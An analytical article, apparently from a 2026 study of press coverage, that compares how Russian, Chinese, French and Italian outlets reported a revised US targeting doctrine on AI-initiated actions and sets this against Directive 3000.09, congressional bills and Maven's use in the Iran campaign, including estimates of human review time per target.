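| Punto Informatico (Italian) | directly takes the initiative in actions; "can start attacks" in the subheading | merely supervise | a soldier had to start every attack |
| Sputnik (Chinese) | initiates actions | control | humans initiate actions |
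| Amoussou (French) | could launch certain steps of the process | supervise | a human operator initiates each action |

Life.ru's "observation" is the closest of the four translations to "monitoring". Sputnik kept "initiate" for both people and machines, but described the machines as under human control. A Chinese reader could easily take that to mean a person approves each action, and would then find it hard to see what the Pentagon had changed.

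The Chinese wording may have come through a Russian translation. The Russian word *контроль* can mean either monitoring or control, so "monitoring" could have become *контроль* in Russian and then "control" in Chinese, with each step a defensible translation. This is a guess, and at least one Russian version, Life.ru's, used "observation" instead.

Punto Informatico interpreted the vague word "actions" as attacks, while Amoussou interpreted it as steps in a process. Amoussou's version is safer because it is true on both readings. But he also assures readers that people keep control of engagement, and together the two statements imply that "actions" excludes releasing a weapon. Unless Bloomberg's story supplied that limit, he had no better grounds for ruling out weapon release than Foglio had for assuming it.

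Some of the errors thus make the doctrine sound more reassuring than it is, and others more alarming. Translation is only partly to blame. Wondrasek was working from the English phrase but still wrote that the doctrine moves people "from initiating strikes to monitoring AI-initiated ones". In the next sentence, Wondrasek describes the commander as supervising "AI-generated target recommendations". These are different readings of the doctrine, because recommending a target is not the same as initiating a strike.

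### From "initiates actions" to "chooses strike targets"

To get from the phrase to Life.ru's headline, a reader needs four premises:

1. The revision foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.
2. Those actions are part of targeting.
3. They include deciding which target to strike.
4. The Pentagon will put such systems to use.

Bloomberg reported the first, and the second is close to certain, since the doctrine is about targeting. The fourth goes further than Life.ru's own article. But the headline is unsupported mainly because the third has not been established. Targeting also includes nominating and ranking targets, and software can start either while a person chooses the target.

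A few parts of the unpublished text could supply the premise that Life.ru's claim lacks. If the revision lets commanders delegate the validation of targets or the approval of the target list to software, as they already can to other people, then Life.ru was right that software would choose the targets. A change to the "target" step of the faster sequence, when the decision to engage is made, could have the same effect. A sentence allowing AI only to nominate targets would not be enough, though Life.ru's editors might fairly reply that whoever writes the shortlist does much of the choosing.

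### From "initiates actions" to "entrusts attacks to algorithms"

Punto Informatico's headline starts from the same first premise and needs different ones after it:

1. The revision foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor.
2. Those actions include attacks.
3. To let AI start an attack under supervision is to entrust the attack to it.
4. The arrangement is already in force.

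The third is a fair use of words, because people can entrust work to subordinates and still supervise them, and the Italian verb *affidare* allows for that as easily as "entrust" does. The fourth comes from the headline's present tense, and the reported phrase doesn't establish it. The article lacks the second, which it needs most.

Foglio seems to reason that if soldiers used to start every attack and the doctrine overturns that logic, as she writes, then AI must now start attacks. But even if people start every action today, including attacks, the phrase "AI initiates actions" becomes true as soon as AI starts one kind of action, such as a sensor search. The old rule was probably also less rigid than she suggests. Kane and Chaudhry recall that US Patriot air defence batteries ran in a largely automatic mode over Iraq in 2003, and the Pentagon defined operator-supervised weapons years before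 the revision.

She also says the change aims to cut the time between spotting a target and firing at it. This aim links the revision closely to firing, which may have encouraged her reading. But most of the delay could come from the steps in between, which are identifying the target, matching a weapon to it and requesting approval. AI could shorten all of these without starting the attack.

The doctrine would supply the missing premise if it defined "action" to include the use of weapons, or if it said that a strike goes ahead unless someone objects. It would rule that premise out if it reserved every decision to engage for a commander. Amoussou's article opens by attributing such a principle to the revision, but doesn't show whether the principle came from the text of the doctrine or from the official defending it.

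## What US rules require of humans, before and after the revision

Punto Informatico's headline also depends on Foglio's claim that, before the revision, a soldier had to start every attack. No published US rule required this, although a Pentagon official has described the rules in much the same way.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, governs how the department designs, tests, buys and uses weapons that operate partly on their own. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and replaced it with the current version on 25 January 2023. The targeting doctrine is a separate document, and its April 2026 revision did not change the directive.

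### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's main requirement is that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This rule governs how the weapons are designed, and the judgment it protects covers the use of force in general, not just the decision to fire a particular shot. Suppose a captain decides that a threatened ship needs its automatic gun, sets the conditions under which the gun may fire and orders the crew to switch it on. The captain has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody pulls a trigger for each incoming missile.

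The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress and updated in March, interprets human judgment as wider human involvement in deciding "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

Other clauses make the requirement somewhat more concrete. The services must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat them. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise the required judgment.

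### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how advanced the technology is. The Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself after someone activates it. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which the Congressional Research Service calls human-supervised, does the same, but its operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects the target or specific target group.

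| Type of weapon | Common label | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | In the loop | The operator | Not needed |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop | The weapon, while an operator can stop it | Needed, except for some defensive uses against equipment |
| Other autonomous | Out of the loop | The weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

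Even a semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones selected and time the shot. If a soldier marks a tank on a screen and the weapon waits for a clear line of fire, the soldier has chosen the target but not when to fire. It is debatable whether the soldier "started" that attack, and applying Foglio's rule would require settling that.

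The operator may not select a whole class of targets. Under the directive's glossary, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. The glossary states this limit outright, though Just Security treats it as something the official examples only suggest. Just Security also raises a harder case, which remains unsolved. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one at a time, they have to identify which ones belonged to the original formation, a judgment the operator never made.

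### The senior review and its exemptions

Senior officials must normally approve a weapon that selects its own targets before formal development and again before the forces field it. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that lawyers have examined the weapon.

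The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of use:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming its electronics

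A weapon that selects people as targets for lethal force therefore needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it for "urgent military need". The design requirement and the law of war still apply after a waiver. The 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

The exemption for defending bases and ships is the clearest evidence against Foglio's claim. An operator-supervised gun that shoots down missiles starts each engagement itself, and the Pentagon considers this ordinary enough to exempt from senior review. The practice is older than the directive, since Patriot batteries ran largely automatically over Iraq in 2003. Foglio could reply that by "attacks" she meant offensive strikes, not shooting down missiles in defence. Most readers would take the word that way, although the law of war also counts defensive violence against an enemy as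 an attack. But offensive weapons that select their own targets can also be approved, so the general rule she describes did not exist for them either.

Her claim may be closer to the truth as a description of what US forces do. Just Security found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct official statement that it had not. Pentagon officials also repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review process. Congress should know more, because a law passed for 2025 requires the department to send its defence committees a report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons every year until 2029.

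### No ban, and no rule about the loop

The Congressional Research Service states that, "contrary to a number of news reports", US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the 2023 text, also told reporters when it came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

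The directive also does not require a human in the loop, and the word "loop" does not appear in it. In a separate analysis in March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) stated that the requirement for human judgment does not mean the weapons operate with a human in the loop. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news site NOTUS, nonetheless quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive's text does not support this. The official may have been describing current practice, or may have meant only that a person switches the weapon on, a definition of "in the loop" that would cover almost any weapon. Either way, a journalist in Milan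 who believed that a soldier had to start every attack was repeating something close to the Pentagon's own account. Bloomberg's contrast between the revision and today's human-in-the-loop systems would have encouraged the same belief.

A rule like the one Foglio describes could still exist in the rules of engagement for an operation or the conditions attached to a particular weapon's approval, many of which the Pentagon keeps secret. These may require a person to authorise each strike, but they would bind only particular forces or weapons, whereas her article describes a general rule. Long before 2026, the Pentagon was also planning for weapons that choose targets. It wrote the 2012 directive to cover guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets".

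The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 is further, weaker evidence that US rules did not require a soldier to start every attack. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI suppliers in January to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Those safeguards would have been largely redundant if the rules already required a soldier to start every attack. But the Pentagon could also have objected on principle to a supplier setting limits, whatever US rules required.

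### Software that only proposes targets

Much of the AI in the news stories may not fall under the directive. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program such as Maven finds possible targets and helps its user compare weapons, but it carries no weapon. When the user passes a target to an aircrew, the aircraft and its bomb are the weapon system, and a person has selected the target. The attack therefore involves no autonomous weapon, however much of the preparation the software did.

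The directive lists bringing possible targets to an operator's attention among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers the computer in a missile launcher that does this, but a program at headquarters that does the same job can fall outside it. The boundary is uncertain, because the directive leaves the meaning of "weapon system" to the Pentagon's dictionary, and a lawyer could argue that software closely tied to a launcher is part of a weapon system.

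CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, points out that the official test is about what a system does, yet people still apply it to drones and munitions and overlook the software that commands them. To close this gap, the paper proposes counting any "agent", including software that directs other weapons, as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

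That would cover a program that orders a drone to fire, but not one that only proposes targets, since a person still has to act before anything is fired. Bondar and Mande also suggest covering any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". This would include programs that propose targets, but it might also include software that schedules fuel for bombers, and senior officials could not review all of that carefully. Just Security more modestly asks the Pentagon to clarify where AI that proposes courses of action belongs.

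The law of war applies whether or not the directive covers a system. People who authorise, direct or operate weapons under the directive must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. For other software, the law binds the commander directly. The commander may attack only military targets, must take feasible steps to verify them, and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. These duties are the same whether an analyst or a program proposed the target. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS accepted this, saying that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool.

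The US strike on a girls' school in Iran early in the war shows why verification matters. NOTUS reports that the school was labelled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The article does not establish that AI proposed the target. But outdated data can mislead a person who approves a strike as easily as it can mislead a machine, and requiring a soldier to start the attack would not correct the data.

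### The order to rewrite the directive

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, about three weeks before Bloomberg reported on the targeting doctrine. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue it and required annual reviews after that. The previous full rewrite had taken more than ten years.

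The memorandum contains little about what people must do. It calls for AI systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", but does not contain the phrase "human judgment". The nearest equivalent is "controllability", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. Having a person on the loop could meet that standard. The standard also resembles the "human monitoring" in the reported fragment of the targeting doctrine, although nothing public shows that one text influenced the other. Unlike the directive, it applies to all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including software that only proposes targets.

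The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to drop "appropriate levels of human judgment". Reactions in Washington depended largely on how much people trusted the department. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked Hegseth in a letter what the update would include, and told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and so to go to war. Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

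No new version of the directive had become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore the latest available, and it is not known what a revision would require of human judgment. The Pentagon may have met the deadline without saying so, since it also approved the targeting doctrine without an announcement. By law, however, the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

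### Senator Gillibrand's bill

Punto Informatico presented Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, as a sign of growing resistance. According to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026), the act would prohibit the Pentagon from developing offensive, fully autonomous weapons and from using AI to target or launch nuclear weapons or to conduct domestic mass surveillance. The ban on offensive weapons would have changed much less if US rules had already required a soldier to start every attack.

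The bill also addresses the gap around software that proposes targets. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) summarises its principle as letting AI support human judgment without replacing it in "high-consequence decisions", which include support for lethal targeting. The bill would therefore cover a program that drew up a target list, even if it had no weapon attached. But according to Responsible Statecraft, the bill would not restrict semi-autonomous or non-lethal systems, or those used for "so-called defensive purposes", and some arms control experts warned that workarounds in this and similar bills could make them ineffective.

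The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted little of Gillibrand's approach. Its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, mostly follows a text that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, Liang reports. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. It forbids letting AI decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but omits Gillibrand's ban on using AI for nuclear targeting. She got some provisions on AI oversight into the draft, according to her office's *Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026). She still did not vote for the bill in committee, partly because Republicans refused to cut total defence spending.

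All of this happened more than two weeks before Punto Informatico published its article. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons and AI would pass the full Congress.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

The Senate committee kept the directive's central phrase and would write it into law. The law's effect would depend on whether "appropriate" sets a real limit.

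Defenders of the US rule say its vagueness is deliberate. A US government paper of 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no fixed level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This is a good argument for ship defence. A crew with seconds to stop a dozen missiles cannot approve each shot, and a law requiring that could get the crew killed. A staff planning to bomb a building next week has time for many more checks. A fixed requirement would probably be too strict for the crew or too lax for the staff.

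Critics reply that this flexibility lets the Pentagon decide what its own rule means. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the 2023 rewrite a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase. A precise definition of "appropriate" would not address a separate objection from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, that the directive binds only the Defense Department and so does not cover the CIA, despite the agency's record with armed drones.

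The Senate draft partly answers the critics. According to Liang, it requires that operators be able to supervise a system and intervene or shut it down, and that the system record the data and logic behind its selection of targets. Investigators could check both after a bad strike. But the draft still does not specify how much judgment a person must exercise before an attack, and an operator who is able to shut a system down may have exercised very little.

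A vague standard like "reasonable care" can work because courts have applied it for generations, and their published rulings gradually show people what it requires. The Pentagon's word, "appropriate", has no comparable body of cases because the department does not disclose which weapons passed the senior review or how much human judgment the reviewers found sufficient. The testing and design clauses give engineers and reviewers some guidance on what the word means, but outsiders have almost no way to tell when the Pentagon has broken its own rule.

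Recent audits by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, give some reason to want that outside check. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and its plan for responsible AI. Yet Eisner (2026) reported on NPR in October that weapons and other AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines, in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*.

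## What the doctrine foresees, permits and orders

The Pentagon approves autonomous weapons through the senior review in Directive 3000.09, and revising the targeting doctrine does not replace that review. Yet Life.ru wrote about what the Pentagon "will entrust" to AI, and Punto Informatico wrote of a "green light", as if the doctrine's approval in April had decided the matter. Both blur the differences between what the doctrine expects, allows, orders and reports as already happening.

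Suppose an officer is writing about a drone that picks its own targets. Each of these four sentences would need different evidence.

| Kind of statement | The officer's sentence | What would support it | Closest match in the coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We may need this drone one day" | Reasons to expect the need | The sentence on fully autonomous systems |
| Permission | "Commanders are allowed to use it" | Approval from someone entitled to give it | Punto Informatico's "green light" |
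| Instruction | "Units will use it" | An order addressed to someone | None reported from the doctrine |
| Present practice | "Units are using it" | Facts about current operations | The Pentagon official's denial |

### The force of joint doctrine

In the preface to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff offer the text as guidance for the armed forces "in preparing and executing their plans and orders". Doctrine therefore informs orders but is not itself an order, although parts of it do give instructions. The preface states that commanders "will" follow the doctrine unless they judge the circumstances exceptional, and the executive summary states that the commander in charge "will provide" clear targeting guidance to subordinates. A sentence in the revision that uses "will" could also be an instruction, but the reported sentence about fully autonomous systems uses "may".

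Even if doctrine instructed US units to use drones that select their own targets, it would not supply the drones. Before a unit can attack with one, the Pentagon has to buy and test it, senior officials normally have to approve it, and a commander has to order its use. The 2018 edition also requires targeting to comply with the rules of engagement, the law of war and agreements on other countries' sovereignty. A passage foreseeing such drones would not meet any of these conditions.

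Australia's targeting doctrine, *ADDP 3.14—Targeting*, is blunter about the limits of doctrine. It calls its guidance authoritative but states that "doctrine is not policy and does not have legal standing". The US preface has no such sentence, but the US similarly separates doctrine from policy. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs directs the writing of joint doctrine, while the deputy secretary of defense has the power to waive the senior review of a weapon.

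A permission in the doctrine might also cover something that was already allowed. Horowitz (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a year before the revision, that US policy did not require a human in the loop. If the new text lets AI start strikes under supervision, it changes what the forces expect to do, and perhaps what they train for, without lifting a ban.

In a more reassuring report, Amoussou told readers in Benin that the revision keeps the principle of human control over engagement. Even if it does, a commander who judges the circumstances exceptional can depart from that principle, as from any other part of the doctrine, but not from the law of war or Directive 3000.09.

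### The sentence on fully autonomous systems

Life.ru writes, in quotation marks, that the speed of future combat and adversaries' successes in AI may require the armed forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Muradyan adds "указано в документе" ("is stated in the document"), which is the only explicit attribution of this statement to the doctrine in the Russian, Chinese, French and Italian articles.

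Sputnik's Chinese article has nearly the same sentence without quotation marks or a named source. But it keeps the words "我们的对手" ("our adversaries") and adds "US" in brackets before "military". A Russian state agency would hardly call America's adversaries "ours", so its editors were almost certainly reproducing an American quotation.

The American source of the words could be either the doctrine or an official whom Bloomberg interviewed. The executive summary of the 2018 edition refers to "the adversary" and never to "our adversaries", which is a slight reason to suspect an official. But Muradyan credits the two officials separately for their remarks, so she was keeping track of who said what. The sentence probably comes from the doctrine, though Life.ru and Sputnik may have worked from the same text, and Wondrasek, who gives the most English fragments, doesn't include the sentence.

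If the sentence is in the doctrine, it commits the Pentagon to very little. The English "may" can express possibility or permission, but the Chinese translation uses "可能", which expresses possibility. A translator who read "may" as permission would normally have chosen "可以". The sentence would not be false even if the Pentagon never fielded a fully autonomous system. It also gives no date, mentions no weapon and doesn't specify how fast war must become, or how far rivals must advance, before the need arises.

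The 2018 edition has the same two words in an ordinary passage: "Certain targets may require special consideration or caution." Planners who read that should watch for such targets without treating every target as one. Readers could similarly take the new sentence as advice to be ready.

"Require" is the stronger of the two words. It implies that enemies and the pace of war would force the Pentagon to use autonomous systems. Officials who later wanted such systems could cite the sentence as a warning that had come true. "Systems" is broader than "weapons" and could include a surveillance drone or a program that assigns sensors to targets, though readers of a targeting doctrine have some reason to think of weapons.

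US officers often cite rivals' progress to argue for military AI. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI. His example was a weapon that detects movement through a sensor and fires automatically. In the same article, Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes the landmine as an older weapon that has some autonomy but cannot tell friend from foe. Coffman's weapon might well have the same fault. To justify a US version, the Pentagon would have to show that people are too slow for the task, not just that an enemy has fielded one. This is easier to argue for stopping a salvo of missiles than for bombing a depot.

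### The official's denial

The official's denial that the Pentagon's AI tools select or strike targets autonomously applies only to the present. Life.ru makes this clear by referring to technologies in use "сейчас" ("now"). The Chinese version is less clear because "不会" can mean "do not" or "will not", so a reader could take the denial as a promise about the future.

The Pentagon could expect to need such a tool in 2030 without having one today. It could also be testing a prototype that the forces do not yet use.

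General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was much more forthcoming about the future in the month of the approval. He said at Vanderbilt University on 23 April that autonomous weapons would be a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Defense One's *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). He was answering a question about future warfare, so he did not contradict the official. But he is responsible for joint doctrine, and his remark is better evidence of where the Pentagon is heading than a denial about its present tools.

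Whether the denial is true also depends on what counts as AI. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from a US advocacy group, lists weapons that can select and engage targets under set conditions without a person firing each shot, including the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missiles. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules, whereas newer systems learn from data. The denial can be true if the official meant only systems that learn from data, but it is false if "AI" covers any software that selects and engages targets. Either way, a reader would have been wrong to conclude that no US weapon selects its own targets.

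The official was also an interested party, and none of the articles names the official or gives evidence for the claim. The claim may still be true, and Just Security found no report of a deployed offensive, fully autonomous US weapon, which is consistent with it. But reporters should attribute such a claim, as Sputnik did, rather than state it as fact.

### "Will entrust" and "green light"

Life.ru's headline uses "доверит" ("will entrust") without any condition about how war or rivals develop. "Может доверить" ("may entrust") is only one word longer and would have matched the quoted sentence's degree of certainty, but the headline would still have mentioned the choice of targets, which the sentence does not.

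Headlines often use the present tense for a decision just taken, so Punto Informatico's "affida" ("entrusts") need not mean that algorithms were already carrying out attacks. But the "green light" in the standfirst presents permission as already granted, and targeting doctrine can't grant it. At most, doctrine can direct staffs to plan and train for when someone else grants it.

Some of the confusion may come from the verbs available to the writers:

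- **Italian:** Foglio writes that the doctrine "prevede" systems in which AI takes the initiative. The verb can mean "foresees", but also "provides for", as a law provides for a penalty. She adds "ora" ("now"), which favours the second meaning.
- **French:** Amoussou's "prévoit" has the same two meanings. He removes much of the doubt by also writing "envisage" ("contemplates") and "pourrait" ("could").
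- **Russian:** Muradyan's "допускают" can mean that the new principles permit a change or that they accept it as possible.
- **Chinese:** Sputnik's article refers to the "可能性" ("possibility") of a transition, while its headline has "允许" ("allows").

In this way, a writer could present a forecast as a permission without inventing a fact. But Wondrasek did the same in English, so translation can't be the whole explanation.

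### How a forecast in doctrine can change practice

The editors of both outlets could fairly object that a military rarely writes a prediction for its own sake. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* calls doctrine a body of "authoritative ideas" that gives the forces a common way to approach military problems. If the Joint Chiefs tell thousands of officers to expect AI that initiates actions, those officers may write plans that assume it and then ask for the equipment those plans need.

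Doctrine affects practice most directly through training. The 2018 preface prescribes the doctrine "for operations and training", so a change in the text should change what is taught. It should also affect the doctrine of the separate services. On 1 May 2026, within weeks of the joint revision's approval, the Air Force released its new targeting doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) reports that this doctrine incorporates updates from Joint Publication 3-60, including 50 revised definitions and recent changes to dynamic targeting. The new Air Force doctrine also adds requirements on reducing civilian harm, a subject that Wondrasek says the joint revision covers.

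The newsletter doesn't name the joint edition. A few weeks would be very little time to rewrite a service manual, although the Air Force could have worked from drafts. The newsletter's summary of the targeting changes doesn't mention AI, while its summary of the doctrine on weapons of mass destruction does. The Air Force did not present AI as a main change to its own targeting manual, whatever the joint revision foresees about it.

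Doctrine matters more where the technology is already available. Just Security notes that some weapons can operate with full autonomy and that only doctrine and policy keep them in semi-autonomous use. To switch such a weapon to full autonomy, a unit might need a new setting and new training rather than a new purchase. Doctrine would then be one of the few remaining restraints, so a revision that loosened it could have rapid effects. Directive 3000.09 would still apply, but its own revision was due by September.

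The January 2026 AI strategy shows which way the Pentagon's leaders were pushing. In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) sets out orders from Secretary Pete Hegseth, who writes "I direct" more than a dozen times. Unlike the forecast in the doctrine, many of his orders have an addressee and a deadline:

- Each service chief and combatant commander must name an official within 30 days to bring AI into the way their forces fight.
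- The department's AI office must arrange for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, a requirement that Punto Informatico reported correctly.
- Seven leading projects must give their first demonstrations within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute.

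The strategy also gives commanders a financial reason to comply. Pentagon budget officials will review the funding of any exercise that does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous capabilities. Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Imperfect alignment" probably refers to AI that does not behave as its users intend. An officer planning an exercise would have to weigh the revised doctrine's reported warning about over-reliance on AI against a possible budget cut.

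In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that making the Maven Smart System a "program of record" would give it stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Every US combatant command already used the system. In October, the Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported that the Pentagon planned a separate command for autonomous systems by October 2027.

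The dates complicate the claim that doctrine drives purchasing. Hegseth's strategy and Feinberg's memorandum both came before the April approval, so the doctrine may have recorded a direction that the Pentagon's leaders had already chosen. The Joint Staff's account of years of study suggests that the work began even earlier. In either case, funding and orders already supported the forecast when the public learned of it, so Life.ru's editors had better grounds for writing "will" than their article gave.

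They had much weaker grounds for the rest of the headline. The public text of the strategy orders the forces to adopt AI quickly, but it does not order them to let AI choose targets. It describes even Agent Network, the project closest to firing weapons, as "battle management and decision support". However, the memorandum's public pages do not require human judgment over the use of force, and it also has a classified annex.

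## Whether monitoring leaves humans in control

The Pentagon calls much of its targeting AI "decision support" because a person makes the decision. An editor who had written that machines would choose the targets could answer that this label proves very little. If software lists targets faster than anyone can check them, the approving officer is free to reject any of them but has no particular reason to. In practice, the software has then chosen the targets, even if "initiates actions" is given its mildest reading, that AI only makes proposals and people order every strike.

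That supports Life.ru's headline better than anything in its article does, and Foglio came close to the same point in Punto Informatico when she wrote that the boundary was blurring. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) shares the worry and demands that states keep life-and-death decisions from becoming "de facto automated". Whether the worry is justified for US forces depends less on the wording of doctrine than on how many people check targets, what they can see and how long they have to decide.

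### What a monitor needs

Suppose software alerts a duty officer to a truck that may be a missile launcher. To check the alert, the officer needs time, information about the truck, the skill to interpret it and the power to stop the strike.

An officer monitoring a targeting system needs some information from outside it. With only the software's label and confidence score, the officer has no independent way to check either one. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90% confidence.

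Competence includes knowing when the software tends to fail. According to the same article, Maven's accuracy at identifying objects fell from 60% to below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. An officer who knew this would be more suspicious of an alert on a foggy night. Such knowledge can also fade, and Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns of a gradual "deskilling" of people who leave the work to AI.

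A working stop button isn't enough to give an officer the power to stop a strike. A captain takes a personal risk by halting an attack that a general wants finished by dawn, and usually takes none by letting it proceed.

A monitor who lacks any one of these gets little use from the rest. An expert with an hour to spare will still approve a bad target if the only photograph is ten years old. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) addressed its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) to the two armed services committees. The letter covers time and information with the phrase "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". The Pentagon's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", mentions neither, though Directive 3000.09 requires trained operators and clear controls.

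### Maven and the pace of the Iran campaign

The US air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that the Maven Smart System combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield during the campaign. It also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed a direction of attack and munitions. Officers could ask for lists of radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

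Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven replaced "eight or nine systems". Moving between those systems was presumably slow, but it may also have given staff more chances to notice discrepancies between them. Air Force Times reports that the software also drafted legal justifications for the strikes. A lawyer who opens such a draft starts with an argument for attacking rather than the bare facts.

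The published target numbers count different things. According to Air Force Times, the Washington Post reported that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives a similar figure for the targets Claude suggested that day. Stanley stated in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. On 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, according to Klare.

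All the strike counts come from the US government or from reporting on its operations, but they are consistent with one another. If forces hit about 1,000 targets on the first day and 2,000 in the first four days, they averaged a little over 330 a day on the next three. The White House total implies about 320 a day for the remaining 34 days, so the first day was exceptional.

Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who broke the story of the revised doctrine, told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models such as Claude, and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe the system's capacity, and nobody has reported 5,000 strikes in a day.

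### Minutes per target

The following calculation is only an illustration, because the number of people who checked targets is not public. It assumes that 25 checkers are on duty around the clock, without breaks, which gives 25 × 1,440 = 36,000 minutes of work a day. It also assumes that three of them, an analyst, a lawyer and a planner, must look at each target. Each then has 36,000 ÷ (3 × targets per day) minutes per target. The last column shows how long one officer would have per target if that officer personally approved every target around the clock.

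| Rate | Targets per day | Time for each of three checkers | Time for a single approving officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House count, 38-day average | about 342 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| Stanley's declaration, 96-hour average | 500 | 24 minutes | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 12 minutes | 1 minute 26 seconds |
| Maven's reported capacity | 5,000 | 2 minutes 24 seconds | 17 seconds |

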